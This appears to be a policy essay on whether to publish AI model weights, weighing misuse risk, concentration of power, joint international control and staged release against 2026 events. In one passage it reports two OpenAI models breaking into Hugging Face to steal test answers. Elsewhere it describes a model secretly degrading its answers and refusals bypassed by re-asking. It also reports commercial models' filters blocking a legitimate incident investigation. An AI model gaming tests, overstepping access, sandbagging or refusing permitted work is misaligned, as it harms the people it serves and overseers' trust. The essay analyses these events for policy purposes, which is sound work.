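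Others think people invoke the unilateralist's curse too freely. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring it up when they want to stop someone else from doing something. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat it as a problem for all agents, including those who allow for it in their decisions.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for AI, because companies read the same research and hire from the same small group of people. If all ten companies made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken release would be 16 percent, the same as for one company. The true chance is presumably between 16 and 82 percent.

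The curse applies to secret development as well as to publishing. A company that decides to build a superintelligence may be the most optimistic of those able to try, so anyone who cites the curse against open weights should worry about secret development too. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something useful. A treaty that every country must ratify can fail because one government is too pessimistic, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a good resolution.

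### Releases that nobody can undo

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can fix a fault overnight or cut off a dangerous user. Once it has published the weights, it can't do either. People can copy them indefinitely and, as Özcan and colleagues explain, can cheaply remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little more. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but it is unlikely to deter someone willing to break the law.

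A developer that isn't sure whether a release is safe has a reason to wait, since it can publish later but can't take a release back. But waiting can also do harm, for example if the model would have helped doctors in the meantime, and a released model becomes less dangerous as defences improve, even though people still have copies of it. The developer also may not control the timing, because somebody might steal the weights or another company might publish something just as capable.

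Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a more general reason for caution. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care.

As an example of a black ball, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in any large population would want to use it, and one would be enough to destroy a city. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will eventually become extremely likely unless governments become able to stop almost any individual from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, to solve the most dangerous conflicts between countries, or both. By devastation he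 means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a good argument against the view that openness is always best, but it doesn't show that secrecy works. In his thought experiment, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs try to guess why, and scientists abroad make the discovery anyway. Secrecy delays the discovery, and somebody has to use that time to build a defence.

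Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, through devices worn around the neck, for the worst cases. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. He acknowledges that a despot could abuse such a system. A world government would carry a similar risk, since the wrong people could capture it and hold power permanently.

### Counting the holders

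The same formula shows why many people find open weights frightening. Suppose each person who has a very powerful model has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident.

| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

On these invented numbers, the risk in the first year is about sixty times as high with 1,000 holders of the model as with ten. But the calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer.

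Defenders would have the model too. If the 1,000 holders together repair enough weaknesses to cut each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.01 percent, the total falls from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. To bring the total down to the 1 percent we had with ten holders, each holder's chance would have to fall to 0.001 percent. A hundred times as many holders therefore need defences that are about a hundred times as good. That might be possible in computer security, where one repair can protect millions of machines. It is much harder to imagine for an engineered virus, because people have to be vaccinated one at a time.

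If only a few hold the technology, one of them may also seize power, perhaps in the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Suppose 1,000 holders with good defences face the 9.5 percent risk just mentioned, and none can dominate the others. Ten holders face a 1 percent risk of catastrophe plus some chance that one of them takes over permanently. If a takeover is as bad as a catastrophe, ten holders are more dangerous than 1,000 once the chance of a takeover exceeds about 8.6 percent a year. If defences don't improve at all, that threshold rises to about 63 percent.

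The holders also differ from one another. A thousand university laboratories would probably be much safer than a thousand anonymous strangers, and publishing weights gives them to both. An equally capable model may also be on the internet already, in which case one more release adds little risk. These factors make the table a poor forecast, but it shows how much safer each holder has to be before wide access becomes tolerable.

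### The plan for atomic energy

Many people propose that governments control the technology together, instead of leaving it to a few companies or opening it to everybody. Governments considered this for atomic energy in 1946. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control all the dangerous stages of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

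The Baruch Plan would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet participation.

Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have had no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Better inspections would have helped the Americans, but wouldn't have made the Soviet government trust an authority in which its opponents could probably outvote it.

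An agreement on AI would face both problems, and verification may be harder. Nuclear weapons depend on uranium, which has to be mined. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which inspectors might find from its power supply or chip purchases, but better algorithms can reduce the number of chips required. Kaplan has acknowledged that outsiders overestimated the training compute of most Claude models, which suggests that monitoring AI from a distance may be unreliable. Once a model has been trained, a thief can carry it away on a few storage drives.

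Joint control may still be possible despite the failure of the Baruch Plan. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because of later treaties that required much less than the plan did. But those treaties took decades, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both built large arsenals by then.

### CERN and Intelsat

Supporters of joint development often ask for a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. CERN's members share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, its convention rules out military work, and it publishes its results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a similar project for AI in 2017, and European politicians have since adopted the phrase.

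People use the CERN analogy for two nearly opposite ideas. Some want a shared laboratory that publishes what it learns, much like Konwinski's commons. Others want a single secure site that builds the most powerful AI and does not release it, while governments forbid anyone else to try. CERN is a good model for a shared laboratory but a poor one for a monopoly, because it never had to stop anyone else from building an accelerator, and its discovery of the Higgs boson gave no one a military advantage.

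Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a different model, based on the international organisation that ran a global network of communications satellites. The network had commercial and strategic value as well as scientific interest. The United States could have built it alone but wanted allies and prestige in the Cold War. It signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964, only two years after deciding to seek one. By 1969 the satellites reached every inhabited continent, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing.

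The United States started with about 60 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would keep more than half. But on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed support from members with another 12.5 percent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. In return for this early control, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent.

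Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its power, but it isn't very good evidence that such a country would do so with AI, which has far greater military value. Intelsat also never included the Soviet Union, which set up a small rival network. The rival network did little harm because two satellite networks can coexist peacefully, but a rival AGI project could restart the race that joint control was meant to end.

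Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model in detail. The United States, eight allies and any later members would pay companies to build AGI and stop all other frontier training. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that two thirds would have to agree to decrypt them. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the equity.

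Founders would get votes in proportion to their investment. The United States would hold 52 percent and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release weights, would need two thirds of both the votes and the founders. The founder requirement is the more important safeguard because the United States might meet the vote requirement alone. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the equity but would get no votes. If they bought all of it and only voting equity counted, the American share would be 52/77, slightly over two thirds. The United States would then need only five other founders to agree.

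The shutdown switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. But if any one founder could use them alone, the unilateralist's curse would return. If each of the nine founders had a 5 percent chance per year of shutting the project down by mistake or in a quarrel over something else, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 37 percent. Requiring several founders to agree would make such a shutdown less likely, but would also give a country planning a takeover more time.

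Forethought says this analysis is tentative and doesn't currently plan to continue it. It thinks a joint project would be less likely than an American one to produce a dictatorship, but more bureaucratic and harder to protect from spies. Compared with regulated private companies, a joint project could stop the race and allow a pause, but would concentrate power and perhaps reduce innovation. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought doubts that governments would agree to it.

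The worst risk is that somebody captures the project. Because a monopoly has no competitors, its owners can slow down for safety, but nobody outside can resist them. Forethought's earlier report leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' promises after one of them had gained a decisive advantage. This gap is serious because the checks matter most in that case.

### Staged release

Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers open a model further as they collect evidence that it is safe. A company might start with its own tests and then let independent experts try to misuse the model. Next, it could let the public use the model on the company's computers, where it can watch for abuse, and give the weights to selected researchers. It would let anyone download the weights only after all these steps. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language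 model, by releasing larger versions over about nine months.

The main advantage of releasing a model in stages is that the company can stop or turn back at every step except the last. Staged release also gives defenders a head start. If a model is good at finding software flaws, the people who maintain the software can use it for a few months before criminals can.

However, a hosted model may be safe because its safeguards work, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. Before publishing the weights, the company therefore needs outsiders to retrain the model and see how dangerous they can make it. Even then, someone may later find a better method than the testers did.

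Özcan and colleagues go slightly too far when they warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence that open weights are safe. Millions of downloads without a catastrophe are decent evidence about those models, but very little evidence about a model that can do things the earlier ones couldn't.

A fixed delay also becomes harder to choose when AI improves quickly. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones. If progress has since doubled in speed, a model twelve months behind now lacks as many improvements as a model two years behind did then. That may be good for safety, since defenders get more help from the newest models, but it widens the gap in power between the companies and everyone else.

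A single cautious company can't make staged release work. As Özcan and colleagues note, developers have no common standard for when a model is safe to publish, so one company can withhold a model as dangerous while another publishes something similar. Staged release also doesn't address Konwinski's complaint that companies assume these decisions are theirs to make. An independent body could decide when a model moves to the next stage, but it would need the expertise to judge the tests and the authority to refuse.

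### Facts that bear on the choice

High stakes make every mistake more costly, including the mistake of closing AI too tightly. They can't tell us which mistake is more likely. For that we need to know things such as:

- What one person can do with the model that they couldn't already do. If the answer is to kill millions of people, the case for restriction is very strong, however good the other uses are.
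- How quickly defenders can use the same model. Openness is much safer for problems that people can fix everywhere with a software update than for those that take years to fix.
- How many chips it takes to build and run the model. If it takes a great many, governments can monitor AI more easily, and publishing weights does less to spread power.
- What the leading developer would do with its lead. Protecting the lead makes sense only if the developer would use it to be careful and other people could check.
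- How much outsiders can learn without having the weights. If supervised access is enough to find the important flaws, error correction doesn't require full publication.
- Whether rival countries can detect cheating early enough to respond. Without this, a treaty may hold back only the countries that keep it.
- Whether anyone could remove the people in charge of a joint project if they abused it, even after the project had become more powerful than any of its members.

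The answer will differ between models. A government could pay for a public model in a neglected language, require staged release for a model that is good at finding software flaws, and ban the publication of any model that can design a pandemic pathogen.

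## What open releases and attempts at joint control have shown

In the first five months of 2026, the best open models were about four months behind closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. This lag matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights because it is roughly how long defenders have between the day a company first offers a new ability on its own servers and the day anyone can download something similar without safeguards.

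### How far behind open models are

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and measured its lag from the last date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. This test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in as few as 5 percent of simulated reruns of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

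For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. On the stricter test, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at its release, and the lag grows until somebody releases a better open model.

Most other measurements of open models' lag behind the frontier are somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers hacking, as does a study reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results, including a test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

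| What the test measured | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index | Epoch AI | 4 to 6 |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |
| Single hacking skills | AISI | 4 to 5 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | just under 7 |
| Length of hacking task | The Decoder | 5.7 |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
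| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that the general index overstates the abilities of open models. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do this more than closed developers do.

It isn't clear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. AISI's latest figure is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025, but on Epoch AI's general index the lag grew from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in 2026. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

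Chinese companies make most of the best open models. Z.ai makes the GLM models that led both AISI's and Epoch AI's hacking tests, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are its main rivals. Outside China, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

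Followers seem to need much less computing power than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored only slightly higher and took roughly eleven times as many, although Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Better methods may explain part of the difference, and so may distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

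None of these figures includes models that companies haven't released. Suppose a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, and open models are six months behind the public one. For misuse, the relevant lag is six months, because a criminal can't use the internal model. For concentration of power, it is ten months, because that is how far the company is ahead of anyone who relies on open models. Outsiders can measure how far open models lag behind public ones fairly well, but they can only guess at the lag behind internal models.

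### What a release adds to the danger

OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2, before it published them in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues describe how they retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it may have been slightly ahead of other open models.

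That is good evidence that this release was fairly safe. But a developer that compares each release only with the last one can miss how small increases in risk add up. If every new model made attackers 5 percent more effective than the previous one did, there would be little reason to object to any single release, but ten releases would make attackers 63 percent more effective. A developer therefore also needs to compare its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any open model existed.

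Safeguards did little to limit the open models that AISI tested. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

Since anyone with the weights can also train refusals away, developers may do better by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the data used to train a fairly small model. Their model withstood far more hostile retraining than models with ordinary safeguards, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. It could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. The method looks much less promising for preventing hacking, because a model needs most of the same knowledge to write good software.

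When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the repair before most users receive it, and anyone who reads it can work out what the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but few would do it for $1,000. So even in computer security, where defenders can fix a problem everywhere at once, an open model can help attackers during the days before the fix reaches users.

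The benefit of a lag of several months depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new ability exposes 1,000 weaknesses, and defenders repair 10 percent of those remaining each month. After four months 656 are left, and after seven months 478. If they repair 30 percent a month, 240 are left after four months. In this example, tripling the repair rate helps more than three extra months of secrecy.

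### When closed models refused to help

The best evidence for open weights comes from Hugging Face's response to an attack. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the company, which hosts open models for other people, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face then had to find out what they had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyze it with commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending any of the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

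An AI company could fix part of this problem by giving known security teams a version with looser filters. The teams would still have to send that company their passwords during an attack. They would also have to arrange access beforehand, which a small hospital probably wouldn't do.

The incident is a stronger argument for open weights in general than for publishing the newest models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking but was still good enough to read the logs. A policy of releasing weights half a year late might have served Hugging Face just as well. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

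Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos seems right about hospitals. But the attack on Hugging Face came from closed models, one of which OpenAI never meant to release, so keeping weights private didn't protect the company.

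### Depending on somebody else's model

People who use a closed model also depend on decisions they may not hear about. Konwinski's example is Anthropic's policy for its Fable model, which the company later reversed. Suppose a university team compares two training methods with the help of a model that may secretly give it worse answers, and one method does 10 percent worse. The team can't tell whether the method is bad or the model's answers were deliberately made worse. Downloaded weights would solve this, but so would a rule requiring companies to disclose such limits.

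Governments can interrupt access too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Open weights are dangerous because nobody can take them back, but for the same reason, a business that had built its product on an open model could have kept relying on it.

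Universities can download open models, but they can't easily build their own. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that the company had made offers on that scale to only a few senior people. One such bonus would equal Konwinski's entire pledge to the Laude Institute, and the five largest American technology firms spent that much on capital projects about every two and a quarter hours in 2025.

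Laude's money can do a lot for research that doesn't need a frontier model. Its first large grant gives a new AI laboratory at Berkeley $3 million a year for five years. That is enough to pay a good group of researchers, but it is less than 1 percent of the cost of a training run in the billions.

Marin, a project that the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang launched in May 2025, is probably the clearest working example of open development. Its members publish their code and data, and also their experiments while these are still running, including the ones that fail. Google donated computing power. Marin's first model had 8 billion parameters and learned from about 12.7 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

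6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³

That is about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A model this size is useful for studying how training works, which companies now seldom explain. Researchers can't learn much from it about dangers that appear only in far more capable models, so they would still need access to those models. Marin also relies on a gift from one of the companies it is supposed to be an alternative to.

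### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, nearly matched the best American models in July 2026 and alarmed Silicon Valley. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) credits it with setting off an industry campaign to stop Washington from restricting open weights. The campaign's open letter, dated 24 July, has 25 signatories in the version in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. By 2 August, Willison counted 235, and those who had joined included Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Databricks, which Konwinski co-founded.

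The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. It concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it says that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine. It calls on the government to pay for shared data, give researchers and start-ups more computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions".

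The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for products a company can recall, but thousands of people may have copies of a model's weights by the time anyone has demonstrated a serious harm.

Signing didn't commit anyone to publish anything. Google and OpenAI still sell mostly closed models, so their signatures are weak evidence that they think frontier weights should be open. Axios's *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

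Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect his business from competition without making anyone safer, since legitimate American companies are unlikely to use the models for terrorism. His main fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than America's, and such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret.

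He instead asks for stricter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique, but both sides want targeted legal remedies for its abuse, so their positions on distillation are closer than they sound.

Their main disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where defence is slow. Hugging Face's experience supports the letter, and the attacks on Firefox support Amodei, but neither provides much evidence about biology. He wants to settle the matter by testing models before release, though it is much easier to test what a model enables an attacker to do than how well a country would respond.

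Compulsory tests could also effectively ban the open release of some models. A model that passes only because its company filters and monitors use would fail once anyone could download the weights. Anthropic's position is therefore less hostile to open models than its critics say, but stricter than a promise not to ban them may suggest.

### Open models in Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

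The most relevant proposals treat open models differently. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House draft from June would have government auditors examine how well companies protect their weights and how secure open-source software is. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

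A kill switch works only on a model that somebody hosts, so for open weights the only reliable time to intervene is before release.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026). OpenAI asked Congress to require evaluations before deployment, with rules that depend on what a model can do (Stanciuc, 2026). In the House, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title refers to national transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. It went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September.

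The most capable open models are Chinese, and American rules for blocking releases would restrict Amazon but not Moonshot or Z.ai. If an American model were blocked, Americans could still download an equally capable Chinese one. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because a disease made with AI would threaten China as well.

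The White House has so far avoided this problem because its voluntary framework, which The Next Web says reviews certain closed models for hacking risk, reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. The government therefore most closely examines the models that their makers can still fix after release.

### Pacing the Frontier

Four days after the date of the open-weights letter, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

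In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the statement's list of signatories on its first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The best-known signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, about two months before resigning from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

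Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count of signatures as a share of each company's staff: 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. The statement was only about a day old, and the staff numbers come from LinkedIn and include people in sales and recruiting, so the low shares don't show that everyone else disagreed. But they are too low to support describing the statement as the view of AI workers in general.

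O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, answers the charge that the signatories want to hype their products. He works at Google and signed because he agrees with the statement, and he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Sincere people can still want quite different things, and the comments that signatories left show that these ones do:

- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but prefers a researched plan to one that somebody improvises in a crisis.
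- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't be excessive.
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many proposals for a pause put control of AI into a few hands.
- Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules for public models alone would push the most advanced abilities into private systems that outsiders can't examine.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants America to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advance.

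Houghton's worry connects this statement to the argument over open weights. A rule that delays releases but not research would widen the gap between what companies have and what everyone else can use. Such a rule would make the world safer from criminals but more dependent on the companies.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the statement is too mild. It opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares replies that if experts disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agrees that the opening is soft, but thinks a blunter text would have attracted far fewer signatures.

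OpenAI backed both the letter on open weights and the pacing statement, and the two can conflict. If the American companies stopped improving their models for a year while open developers, six months behind, continued at their old speed, the open models would catch up after six months. For the rest of the year, the pause would protect nobody from them. Followers would probably slow down too, because distillation requires a better model to copy, but nobody knows by how much. A long pause would therefore need Chinese developers to join it, or much better evidence that they couldn't keep advancing alone.

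### From a statement to a working agreement

In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework. They said coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe from the rush to build highly capable AI (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly having such an agreement already. The Associated Press reports their claim that the companies' leaders broke competition law when they publicly supported slowing down. Whatever the court decides, the case shows why companies hesitate. An agreement among four competitors to delay their products may prevent a disaster or cheat their customers, and it could look much the same in both cases. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks,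 while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. A government-run scheme with published rules would be easier to defend in court than a private understanding.

The agreement would also have to define which models it covers. California's frontier AI law applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so an agreement with the same threshold could miss some of the most capable models in the world. Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta, signed the pacing statement but wants any scheme to measure risk directly and avoid arbitrary thresholds. Measuring risk would be better, but inspectors would then need to test models as well as count chips.

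International progress has been slow, and the nearest thing to a success concerns autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference agreed to start drafting rules. Experts have two years to write them, and the governments haven't decided whether the rules will be binding. By then, if open models stay as far behind closed ones as they are now, they will have passed today's best closed models and improved for more than another year.

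Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta who signed the pacing statement, finds a more hopeful precedent in the treaty that protected the ozone layer. That treaty worked very well, but manufacturers could sell other chemicals in place of the ones they gave up, whereas a country that stopped developing more capable AI would have no substitute. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggests starting with only the United States and China, which would at least mean fewer governments to persuade.

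### What nobody has counted

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many attacks use open models and how many use closed ones. When Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, it didn't know which kind was involved. Without such a count, we can't tell whether open weights have made crime noticeably worse or whether criminals mostly misuse hosted models.

Laboratory tests only partly fill the gap. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the models it tested would probably do worse against a well-protected company. But its testers didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, and a determined attacker would. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about anything except hacking, and Amodei worries most about biological dangers.

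The benefits of openness are no better measured. The July letter says that many outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, but gives no figures. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving one group of researchers a model's weights and another group supervised access to the same model, then counting the serious flaws each group found. The more of these flaws only the group with the weights found, the stronger Konwinski's argument for openness would be.
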